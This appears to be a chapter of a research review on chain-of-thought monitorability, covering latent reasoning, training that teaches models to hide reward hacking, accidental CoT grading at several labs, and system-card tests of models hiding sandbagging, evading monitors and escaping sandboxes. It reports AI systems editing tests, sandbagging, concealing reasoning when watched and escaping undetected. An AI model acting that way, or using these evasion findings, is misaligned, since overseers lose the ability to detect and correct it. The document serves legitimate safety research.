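In August, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested what happens to monitoring when a model stops writing out its reasoning (*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*). They compared four versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. One answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, used latent reasoning, which is not written out. CODI learned to imitate a model that reasoned in writing. SIM-CoT also had a decoder, a second network that learned to turn each latent thought back into the written step it replaced.

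The researchers added a correct hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020", to math and common-sense questions. They counted the model as relying on the hint only if it gave the suggested answer with the hint and a different answer without it. A monitor therefore can't do well just by checking whether the answer matches the hint, since the model might have reached the right answer by itself.

The latent models did not follow such hints at first. On mathematics, a correct hint lowered CODI's accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7%. Ferreira and colleagues therefore gave all four versions extra training until they followed hints readily and answered more than 93% of the hinted questions correctly. They saved copies during this training so they could compare models that relied on hints equally often.

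The type of question and what the monitor could see mattered more than whether the model reasoned in writing. On mathematics, the written reasoning was useful because the working often led to a different number from the answer, which exposed the hint. The text revealed less on common-sense questions, where many lines of reasoning can support the same answer. The model also didn't need written reasoning on these questions, as it scored 62.9% when it wrote out its reasoning and 68.3% when it answered directly.

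The most consistent monitor was a probe on the model's activations at the answer, which worked whether or not the model had reasoned in writing. A monitor trained on text recovered from the latent thoughts could match the probe on mathematics but not on common-sense questions. On unfamiliar question sets, the monitors kept most of their accuracy in mathematics but lost some on common sense.

Ferreira and colleagues therefore show that a model can still be monitored after it stops writing its reasoning. But their result is weak evidence that larger systems could be monitored too. They trained the models to follow one kind of hint and trained the probes on labelled examples of the models doing so. An overseer has no labelled examples of a plan nobody has seen before. Following a hint also takes almost no reasoning, so the experiment doesn't test the danger that depth is supposed to measure,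 a long plan carried out entirely in latent thoughts.

### What makes the two abilities grow

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models affect no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a CoT. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase CoT controllability.

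The study measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which reflects how much probability a model gives to the tokens that actually come next in a text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to N successive tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The study used the perplexity of the base model, which is the network after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

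The link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning makes sense because human writing often states conclusions without the working behind them. To predict the answer that follows a sum in a textbook, a network has to do the sum in its activations. Training a network to predict text better therefore rewards it for doing more computation in a single pass. In OpenAI's 2025 comparison of models of different sizes, larger networks were harder to monitor than smaller ones of equal capability, which fits this explanation.

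This is the most troubling of the four findings, because developers can hardly avoid it. They can choose not to use a looped architecture, but lowering perplexity is the purpose of pretraining. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence that lower perplexity consistently goes with greater no-CoT ability, and urged every leading company to publish how its base models' perplexities relate to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. If the relationship is stable, a company could estimate a model's no-CoT horizon before starting reinforcement learning. But successive models usually differ in size, data and design as well as perplexity, so the correlation doesn't show how much each change contributed.

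The finding on architecture fits the theory of opaque serial depth, since a design that allows more computation between words lets the model do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI and its critics dispute how much recurrent depth contributed to the fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, and the finding doesn't settle that question.

The November study's finding on reinforcement learning conflicts with OpenAI's own work from March, in which controllability fell as the small OLMo model trained. Both results could be right. The March run rewarded only mathematics, and if the model's reasoning grew longer, that alone would have made it harder to control. A large company's training also rewards models for following complicated instructions, and that skill might carry over to instructions about the CoT. This explanation is a guess, but the conflicting results mean developers can't assume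 reinforcement learning will keep controllability low. OpenAI said in March that it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

Model-generated data could increase controllability. *Astra is hard to monitor* raises the possibility that pretraining data now contains many examples of AI companies monitoring chains of thought, from which a model could learn what monitors look for. Sheffield and colleagues describe a more specific risk from distillation, the common practice of training one model on another's outputs. A model with little opaque depth that is distilled from a much deeper one might learn a skill it could not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. They recommend that companies disclose whether they distil from models with high opaque depth.

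OpenAI's forecast that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor is based on these four findings. In March, OpenAI had judged that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. Before models are released, Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI track the properties that make them monitorable. In December, they reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

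OpenAI also warns that both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability. The tests measure what a model can do when told to, and a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning from habit. Low scores don't guarantee monitorability either. In the medical experiment by Bürger and colleagues, the models would have failed a no-CoT test of the same diagnoses, yet their reasoning left out the influence of the patient's sex. Developers can also damage monitorability by penalising what a model writes in its CoT, even if its controllability score stays low.

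A rise in either ability is therefore a reason to rerun the monitoring tests on tasks hard enough that the new model still has to write out its reasoning.

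## Training experiments that weaken or restore the reasoning signal

A developer that finds plans to cheat in a model's CoT may want to penalise them during training. The penalty can remove the plans from the text while the model continues to cheat.

Suppose that during reinforcement learning (RL), the calendar agent earns a reward only if the test passes and a monitor finds nothing suspicious in its CoT. Its first 100 attempts might come out like this.

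| What the agent does | Attempts | Test passes | Monitor flags the CoT | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to repair the program and fails | 50 | No | No | 0 |
| Repairs the program | 10 | Yes | No | 1 |
| Writes a plan to edit the test, then edits it | 36 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Edits the test without writing a plan | 4 | Yes | No | 1 |

Training makes all 14 rewarded attempts more likely, including four silent cheats. The penalty therefore encourages silent cheating as well as the honest repairs the developer hoped for. Silent cheating may spread faster, because the same trick works on every job while each repair is a new problem. As training continues, the monitor flags fewer runs, just as it would if the agent had stopped cheating.

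### The first demonstration

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, showed in March 2025 that this happens in practice. The paper first reports that monitoring worked. While one of OpenAI's most advanced models was training on programming tasks, it found two ways to skip the tests, and both spread to nearly every kind of task. The researchers could identify these hacks afterwards with a simple text search, so they knew which runs were bad. A GPT-4o monitor caught 95% of the bad runs when given the reasoning and the actions, and 60% when given only the actions.

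The researchers then let a monitor help set the reward. They gave less advanced agents small programs with failing tests. The agents were able to edit the tests, although the instructions forbade it. A run counted as cheating if every test passed but at least one failed once the researchers undid the agent's edits to the tests. This check didn't depend on the monitor, so it could still detect cheating that the monitor missed.

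When the reward depended only on the tests, the agent cheated more and more, but it wrote openly about this in its CoT. Halfway through training, a monitor that read only the CoT caught nearly every case. When the reward also penalised setting off that monitor, the agent cheated less and produced more honest solutions. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. Typically, the penalised agent wrote in its CoT about a few possible repairs and some files to check, then changed a test so that it would always pass.

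Early in training, the penalty looked like a clear improvement, with more honest solutions and no extra cheating. To compare the agents fairly, Baker and colleagues let each one retry until the monitor accepted a solution, up to 32 times. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating became much more common among the penalised agent's accepted solutions, while the other agent's rate stayed low. A developer with a reliable check for cheating could have stopped training at that point. Baker and colleagues doubt that developers will have such a check as tasks grow more complicated, so they advise against penalising the CoT.

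Using the monitor only as a filter also has a drawback. Midway through training, the unpenalised agent often failed to produce any acceptable solution in 32 attempts, although a developer would at least know that something was wrong.

The monitor in this experiment could not see the agent's actions. If it had seen them, it would have had a good chance of noticing such crude edits. The cheating also took very little thought, and Baker and colleagues expect complicated hacks to be harder to carry out without readable reasoning. Their result therefore shows that training can remove a model's habit of writing down its intentions, but not its need to write on tasks that require long reasoning.

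### Accidental grading at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Leading developers now try to keep the CoT out of the reward. Three of them have disclosed cases in which they failed.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. According to passages from Google's safety report that Cheng quotes, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent during the run, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

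The 61% figure overstates what a monitor would have lost. At the end of the run, the CoT still mentioned about 64% of hacks, down from 89%. The two measures can differ because a model may mention a hack once where it used to mention it several times. The number of silent hacks still grew a great deal, roughly quadrupling if the features of the solutions are a good guide to how many hacks there were.

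At OpenAI, graders (language models that help set the reward) could sometimes read the CoT during the training of released models. The company built software to detect this exposure and ran it on records of past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the runs. This matters particularly to OpenAI, which calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases, its arguments that a system is safe enough.

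Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's follow-up. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, saw an early draft and discussed it with OpenAI staff. OpenAI had made several checks:

- It compared the scores from graders that could and could not see the CoT, and found no clear difference.
- It tracked its monitorability score through the affected stages of training. The score stayed fairly constant.
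- It trained GPT-5.4 Instant again and found the monitorability score unaffected. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It ran separate experiments in which it deliberately graded CoTs. Various amounts of training failed to change the properties it measured, such as how confident the CoT sounded. All but one of these experiments graded more samples than any of the accidents had.

Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern raised by the exposure. The remaining concern is about rare kinds of text. For example, the model might mention a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the graded runs, and the grader might lower the reward only in those runs. That would be 15 of every million runs overall (the review gives a figure ten times too high). The model could then learn to stop mentioning the goal without any change in the rest of its reasoning or its monitorability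 score. Redwood put the chance that the exposure had suppressed such mentions at perhaps 3%.

Even in that case, the CoT would probably reveal a harmful action while the model planned it. Developers would mainly lose evidence about the model's goals, which they need when deciding whether to release the model or train a successor on its outputs.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders could also see Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this.

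Redwood argues that reading 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of inputs contained a CoT, the chance of missing all of them would be

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002

The same check would catch an error that affects one sample in 10,000 only about 1% of the time. A more thorough method is to change the CoT in many recorded runs, keep everything else the same, and see whether the reward changes. Redwood guessed that a reliable process would take one person a couple of weeks.

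Redwood had no measurement of how the 8% exposure affected Anthropic's models. It noted that Anthropic's risk report doesn't depend much on CoT monitoring and that protecting the CoT had not been a top priority for the company. In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping CoTs out of the reward. OpenAI later found that it had not always done so, which suggests that outsiders can tell little about whether a company does this unless the company discloses it.

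### What experiments and accidents can establish

A planned experiment can establish cause. Baker and colleagues changed only the reward, and they could count the cheats that the monitor missed. But they penalised the CoT in every run, using a monitor that looked specifically for hacking, on tasks they had made easy to cheat on. OpenAI's grader, by contrast, saw the CoT in 1.5% of runs, and as far as anyone could measure, the CoT had little effect on its grades. The experiment therefore shows the effect of strong pressure, but not how much weak pressure a model can take before its CoT becomes harder to monitor.

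Accidental exposure of reasoning to graders happens at full scale, in the training of models that people use, but there is usually no otherwise identical model trained without the exposure for comparison. The Google and OpenAI cases are the most informative because Google had a comparable run and OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant. The two cases suggest different conclusions, but the training pressure also differed. Google's model was penalized for shortcuts, so its grader had a reason to mark down talk of hacking.

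Connecting the two kinds of evidence requires knowing how the effect grows with the amount of pressure. Redwood Research tentatively assumes that it grows in proportion, and knows of no strong evidence against this. Under this assumption, if the CoT's effect on the reward is one ten-thousandth as large as the reward's overall variation, a billion runs would change the CoT about as much as 100,000 runs in which the CoT alone decided the reward.

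On that assumption, a low percentage isn't reassuring in itself. Redwood guesses that training GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens, and 0.0015% of that is 150 million tokens. Outsiders can't check the guess because the scale of training is commercially sensitive. Different properties of the CoT probably also change at different speeds, so OpenAI's experiments are good evidence about the properties it measured but much weaker evidence about rare admissions. It would help to repeat the experiments with a penalty on some rare, harmless statement and count how many runs it takes for the statement to disappear.

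### Indirect pressure

Hiding the CoT from graders doesn't isolate it from training, because rewards for the output change the same weights that produce the CoT. Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, mainly because they don't sharply separate thinking from output. Rewards for presentable outputs would then shape the thinking too. If that is right, accidentally exposing the CoT to graders mattered less than ordinary training.

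Experiments confirm that a reward on the output alone can damage the CoT. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hadida and colleagues, who found that models trained this way could learn to obscure their reasoning, including on unfamiliar tasks. In an earlier paper on information theory, Anwar and colleagues rewarded small models for completing tasks that contained loopholes. The monitor's accuracy fell sharply in two of three environments, a mathematics set and the proof language Lean 4, although nothing penalised the CoT. Adding a reward for passing the monitor made the damage worse in all three.

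Other training has made reasoning easier to monitor. Xiong and colleagues call monitorability a "free gift" of rewarding answers that a program can verify, and in OpenAI's two large runs from 2025 it rose early and then levelled off. The loopholes may explain the difference. A reward for correct answers favours reasoning that leads to them, but a model that can earn the reward by cheating doesn't need the written solution.

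Developers often add a KL penalty as a safeguard to discourage a model from drifting far from its starting version, but this may make its written reasoning less faithful to its behavior. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to do so during RL. The CoT stopped matching what the model did when training included a KL penalty, but not when the penalty was left out. One possible reason is that the starting model rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty discouraged such text. The comparison involved only two runs.

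Baker and colleagues see a risk even in using a monitor only to find bugs. If developers fix only the loopholes the monitor flags, the hacks the model doesn't mention keep earning rewards and may become more common. Showing users a summary of the CoT and asking which response they prefer could have a similar effect. Baker and colleagues had not observed damage from fixing bugs this way.

#### Rewarding brevity

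Shorter reasoning costs less, so developers have a strong incentive to reward it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, penalizing long responses only when all the model's attempts at a question were correct. They rated its reasoning on Emmons and colleagues' 0-to-4 scales for legibility and coverage, then took the geometric mean of the two scores.

| Question set | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
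|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

These losses are modest given how much shorter the CoT became. On GPQA-Diamond, its average length fell from about 71 sentences to 24. But the model had no reason to hide how it reached its answers, and a remark about cheating is easier to drop than a step in a proof, because the answer doesn't depend on the remark.

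#### Training on text about monitoring

Documents that a model reads in training can also teach it to hide its reasoning. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026) first trained GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers. Further documents described a threat to shut the model down if a monitor reading its CoT found reasoning about concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, and no reward depended on the CoT.

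The model kept denying defects and became vaguer about why. When Anwar, Bakker and colleagues reproduced the experiment, the model denied the defect in 55.6% of the conversations that involved one, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. The original model had denied a defect in 0.7% of such conversations.

The finding supports the concern that real training data containing articles about monitoring could teach models to hide their reasoning. But Haskins and colleagues concentrated such text in a small training set and gave the model something to hide and a reason to hide it. In ordinary pretraining, these articles are mixed with far more other text, and nobody has measured how large their effect is there.

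### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues tried adding a separate stage at the end of training that rewards the CoT for revealing what the model will do, whereas all the pressures above reward it for something else. Their method increases the mutual information between the CoT and the output, given the prompt.

1. Give the model a prompt, and have it write several CoTs, each followed by an output.
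2. For each output, calculate the probability that the model gives it after its own CoT and after each of the other CoTs.
3. Reward a CoT according to how much more probable it makes its own output than the average CoT does.
4. Cap the reward at the level that three-quarters of the CoTs fall below, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones.
5. Penalise the model if its outputs after a given CoT drift too far from those of the original model.

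If x is the prompt, zᵢ a CoT, oᵢ its output and n the number of CoTs, the reward in the third step is

rᵢ = (1/length of oᵢ) × [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) × Σₖ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Suppose the calendar agent makes four attempts at a job. In one, it writes that it will change the expected date, and then does so. That edit has a probability of 0.9 after this CoT and 0.1 after each of the other three, which describe real repairs. The average probability is 0.3, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If all four CoTs had vaguely mentioned tidying up, and the edit had a probability of 0.3 after each, the reward would be log(0.3/0.3), or 0.

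The fifth step adds a penalty that discourages private codes. Without it, the agent could begin every CoT that leads to cheating with "Let me see" and every honest one with "First". The opening words would then predict the output perfectly, but an outsider would not know what they meant. The penalty pushes the agent to keep following each phrase with the outputs that followed it before.

The model being trained supplies all the probabilities, so the method needs no monitor that the model could learn to fool. It also needs no labels, because it rewards information about the whole output rather than a specific property such as cheating. This is useful when developers can't anticipate every kind of misbehaviour. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues add that earlier attempts to reward monitors' accuracy directly brought only limited and inconsistent gains.

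The method was tested on three models with damaged CoTs. For the model trained to be brief, it recovered 56% of the average loss on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80% of the reduction in length, and it recovered 42% on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME. Rewarding longer CoTs did about as well for this model, which is unsurprising because the damage came from shortening them.

The other two models had learned both to misbehave and to hide the misbehavior. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained against a monitor on programming tasks, and the other was the customer-support model.

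| | Misbehaviour | Monitor's recall | Misbehaviour that the monitor missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85% |
| Programming, after | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17% |
| Customer support, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34% |
| Customer support, after | 24.5% | 93.1% | 2% |

The first and last columns are shares of all programming runs, or of all conversations that involved a defect. The programming monitor's false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the limit on drift, its recall reached 54.5%, but its false alarm rate rose to 20.1%. A model rewarded only for length wrote CoTs of about the same length, but the monitor's recall was 3.9%, so longer text doesn't explain the gain.

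The method also helped a small DeepSeek model that had not been deliberately damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor reading partial CoTs became 5 to 11 percentage points better at predicting whether the response would be safe, although the CoTs were slightly shorter.

### Whether the recovered signal is true

Anwar and colleagues distinguish two possible explanations for the gains. One is revelation, where the CoT starts to describe what the model was already doing. The other is replacement, where the model switches to behaviour that is easier to describe. To separate them on the programming tasks, they had the versions from before and after training each write code from both versions' CoTs. Most of the improvement in honest solutions came from the new CoTs, which the old version could also turn into correct code. So the model largely replaced its hacks with honest work it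 was already capable of. The monitor also caught a larger share of the remaining hacks, which is consistent with some revelation.

Replacement is welcome, but it complicates the claim that the training restores a lost signal. A developer who wants to learn what a damaged model's reasoning left out might instead get a better-behaved model and never find out.

A CoT can also predict an output without truthfully explaining it. For example, the calendar agent announces the edit but attributes it to a shortage of time that played no part in its decision. Giving the true reason would not earn it more reward. In a summary of the work, Bakker and Anwar (2026) therefore emphasise consistency between the CoT and the output.

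Some evidence suggests that the training did more than make the CoT consistent with the output. A model could earn the reward by simply copying its final answer into the CoT, but removing such copies hardly changed the monitoring results. Anwar and colleagues also cut CoTs short to see how much the outputs depended on them. The training increased this dependence on the programming and customer-support tasks, but not on the harmful requests. On those requests, the improvement came partly from the model less often planning in its CoT to comply and then giving a safe answer.

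The method probably does little to make CoTs disclose influences like the patient's sex in the medical experiment by Bürger and colleagues. It compares CoTs written for the same prompt, so the patient record is the same for all of them. A CoT that supports one diagnosis already predicts that diagnosis, so stating that the patient's sex influenced the reasoning would add almost nothing to the reward.

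An overseer can stop the edit without knowing the agent's real reason for it, but needs that reason to judge whether to trust the agent with a different job. Anwar and colleagues have also not established how well the gains hold up under further training or deliberate evasion. On the science questions, the method did not make the model meaningfully better at controlling its CoT, which is mildly reassuring.

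A developer who adopted the method would have to interpret later test scores more carefully. The training raises a quantity closely related to what monitorability tests measure, so a high score afterwards is weaker evidence that the CoT would expose something the model had a reason to hide. Anwar and colleagues themselves warn of misplaced confidence and recommend testing with monitors and failures not used to develop the method.

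## Measurements on released models and in real incidents

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the two models on OpenAI's monitorability suite, using Sol as the monitor and scoring by g-mean² after cross-fit filtering. The card also covers measurements by AISI and tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide what it was doing.

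### Astra's scores in ordinary conditions

In the first group of tests, OpenAI did not encourage the models to hide anything. The CoT-only monitor scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, and the full-context monitor scored lower on Astra at most output lengths. The action-only monitor scored higher on Astra, but this did not make up for the other monitors' lower scores, because monitors that could read the CoT still did much better than those limited to actions on both models.

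Most of the fall in CoT monitorability came from Astra writing less. Its CoTs were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and they often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. At the medium effort setting, Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every test. When OpenAI compared CoTs of equal length, the gap mostly disappeared for longer CoTs on three tests, including the impossible coding tasks.

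Astra's reasoning is therefore often about as informative as Sol's when there is enough of it. Astra compares less well with Sol at equal effort, which is closer to what an overseer sees in normal use.

Astra remained harder to monitor on two tests even when it wrote at length. One test concerned destructive actions, and the other added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the CoT left out that influence and gave what looked like an independent reason. Bürger and colleagues found the same kind of omission in their medical experiment.

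Wording also mattered in short CoTs on the impossible coding tasks. Astra often described a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol wrote more plainly that it was getting around the limit. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment, and attributes most of the gap on those short CoTs to where the monitor drew the line between suspicious and harmless.

Only part of the rise in action-only scores reflects a real improvement. On two tests, Astra's final answers mentioned the planted cue more often than Sol's. On another, both models leaked confidential figures while doing an office task, and Astra scored better because it hid this less well. On two more, the difference came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol, and on one of these it depended largely on two missed cases. The average therefore does not show that watching Astra's actions has become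 a safer way to oversee it.

### What Astra could hide when told to

OpenAI also measured how well the models followed instructions about their CoTs (controllability), comparing CoTs of similar length. For CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The increase appeared on all three question sets and all eight types of instruction.

In one example, the models were told to think about anything except the question, which asked them to identify an official with a colourful nickname. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. Sol and GPT-5.5 discussed the instruction and named the official in their reasoning. The question needs only recall, so the example shows that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning, but not that it can carry out long hidden reasoning.

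Other tests directly measured whether Astra could get past a monitor. The table gives the share of cases detected when OpenAI told Astra to hide its conduct.

| Conduct to hide | CoT-only monitor | Monitor that saw everything |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a decoy server | Well below 100% | 100% |
| Sandbagging on multiple-choice questions | Below 11% | Close to 0% |
| Sandbagging on programming tasks | 0% | 2.1% |
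| Solving long mathematics problems on the side | Not given separately | 100% |

Sandbagging produced the worst results. OpenAI asked both models to do badly on 400 questions about dangerous scientific knowledge, and each model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then took the questions that a model had answered correctly under normal instructions but wrongly when asked to do badly, and checked whether a monitor could spot the sandbagging in the CoT. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor's recall was nearly 100% for Sol and below 11% for Astra.

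Some of those wrong answers were presumably unintentional mistakes, which no monitor could identify as sandbagging. But recall on the same test was nearly perfect for Sol, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain much of Astra's result.

The last column for sandbagging needs careful interpretation because it comes from the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which looks for many kinds of misconduct. On the multiple-choice questions, that monitor missed nearly everything from both models, whether or not they were trying to hide, because a wrong answer leaves nothing suspicious in the record of actions. On the programming tasks, the monitor's recall was below 50% even when Astra had no instruction to evade it. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

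Conspicuous misconduct was much easier to catch. In one test, agents working on OpenAI's own code had to sabotage services, for example by disabling monitoring. A dedicated monitor that saw both their reasoning and their actions missed almost none of the successful sabotage. In another test, agents had to escape from a sandbox (a restricted computing environment), and a monitor with full context missed none. The production system was less reliable on the sabotage tasks, and sometimes failed to give an incident the top priority that alerts the security team immediately.

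Astra could also lower its own monitorability score. When OpenAI asked it to be less monitorable on the impossible coding tasks, the monitor caught fewer of its hacks, but asking it to be more monitorable didn't help. Sol's results hardly changed with either request. A model that wrote less openly outside tests than in them would get a misleadingly good score, and Astra can write less openly when asked.

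#### Ability and inclination

Nearly all these tests measure what Astra can do when told to hide, not whether it would choose to hide. One test came closer to measuring that choice. OpenAI asked Astra to attack a decoy server, because it seldom did so unprompted. When monitoring wasn't mentioned, the CoT-only monitor caught every successful attack. When Astra was told that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the monitor's recall fell substantially, even though nobody had asked Astra to hide. Astra wrote much less, and some successful attacks had no CoT at all. This is evidence that Astra tends to reveal less when it knows it is monitored, even without being asked to, but it was already following an instruction to misbehave. On the sandbagging questions, merely mentioning the monitor made little difference.

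Evidence about how often Astra misbehaves of its own accord is more favourable. In a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, it received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. But flags depend on monitoring, so if a monitor can learn less from Astra's reasoning than from Sol's, part of the difference could be missed cases.

Apollo Research, an outside testing group, used a more direct measure, counting the runs in which a model entered false labels in a simulated research task. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra wrote that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of runs at a very high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo therefore judged that the low rates of misbehaviour provided little information about Astra's alignment.

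#### Mathematics that Astra could not do silently

The mathematics test is the most reassuring of OpenAI's results. The researchers chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so it had to reason in writing. They asked it to solve one during a programming task and hide the numerical answer in its code. Astra could solve the problems, but a full-context monitor always noticed the extra mathematics. OpenAI infers that Astra cannot yet hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to misconduct that needs no CoT.

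The experiment doesn't fully support that inference. The monitor had to detect irrelevant mathematics, which stands out in a programming job, whereas a plan to weaken a program would use the same vocabulary as a plan to improve it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, raises a related objection: a model may need to write a lot to carry out a harmful plan, but none of that text has to reveal the harm. The medical experiment by Bürger and colleagues supports his objection. The test therefore makes hidden long calculations look unlikely for now, but it doesn't rule out long, innocent-looking reasoning that serves a harmful aim.

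### The UK institute's measurements

AISI tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI included the results in the system card. On competition mathematics, AISI estimated a no-CoT time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol.

AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. In the earlier worked example, memorised answers tripled the apparent horizon. The same inflation here would put Astra's true horizon at about 10 minutes, still almost three times Sol's. Contamination could therefore explain much of the jump, but it would have to be more severe than in that example to explain all of it.

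On AISI's own controllability test, Astra obeyed the instruction in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. These figures are much higher than OpenAI's 60.9% and 16.1% because the two organisations used different instructions and because OpenAI's figures cover only CoTs within one range of lengths. Both organisations found a large increase from Sol to Astra, and that control weakened as the reasoning grew longer.

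Astra's reasoning was also more compressed than Sol's. AISI could generally follow it but found more unclear phrases, though a reader with more context might understand some of them. That test used single questions, but preliminary evidence suggested that Astra's writing became harder to read later in a long task.

AISI did not have time to test whether Astra could evade a monitor while working as an agent, and it made no claim about how monitorable the model is overall.

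#### Missing summaries

Outside users of OpenAI's models generally see a summary of the reasoning instead of the raw text. In AISI's long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of those summaries were missing. Anyone relying on them to monitor Astra could have seen only its actions for most of such a run.

How much protection is lost this way depends on the model and on what the summary would have contained. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* found that access to GPT-5's raw reasoning raised a monitor's catch rate by over 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which METR had only summaries. The summaries may have dropped the useful evidence, but monitors also caught Claude very often without any reasoning, which left less room for improvement. Separating these explanations would require the raw text.

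#### The December report

In May 2026, AISI described how it expected oversight to erode. Taylor and colleagues followed in December with a report on trends across the models the institute had tested. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives the report's main figures. The report's estimates of the no-CoT horizon are higher than those in the system card.

| | System card, September | Trends report, December |
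|---|---|---|
| Astra | 30.9 minutes | About 40 minutes |
| Model used for comparison | 3.6 minutes (Sol) | About 6 minutes (best earlier model) |
| Ratio | 8.6 | About 7 |

Part of the difference comes from a change of comparison. The card compares Astra with Sol, while the December figure of 6 minutes is the best result among all the earlier models tested. Astra's own estimate also rose by about 30%. A revised set of problems or new estimates of how long students take to solve them could produce a change of that size. The September test was also rushed. In both sets of figures, Astra is far ahead of the earlier models.

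The December report also confirms that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models omit content without being told to.

AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 actually made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for an unreleased or unidentified model that AISI calls DERWENT.

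The 45% excludes refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused at that rate in the weakest sandbox too, undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs there (0.45 × 0.36). AISI also tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated sequences of actions, presumably because these left more evidence.

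OpenAI's finding that Astra's actions had become slightly easier to monitor does not contradict this, because it concerns a different model and comes mostly from tests in which nobody asked the model to hide. The AISI result is more relevant to an overseer who expects an agent to try to hide.

### What Anthropic and Google have published

Comparable figures for other companies' models are scarce. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than the company's earlier models. During testing, Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

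Such remarks help an overseer by showing that the test may not reflect ordinary behaviour. They also show that the models know about CoT monitoring, which they would need to know to write with a monitor in mind.

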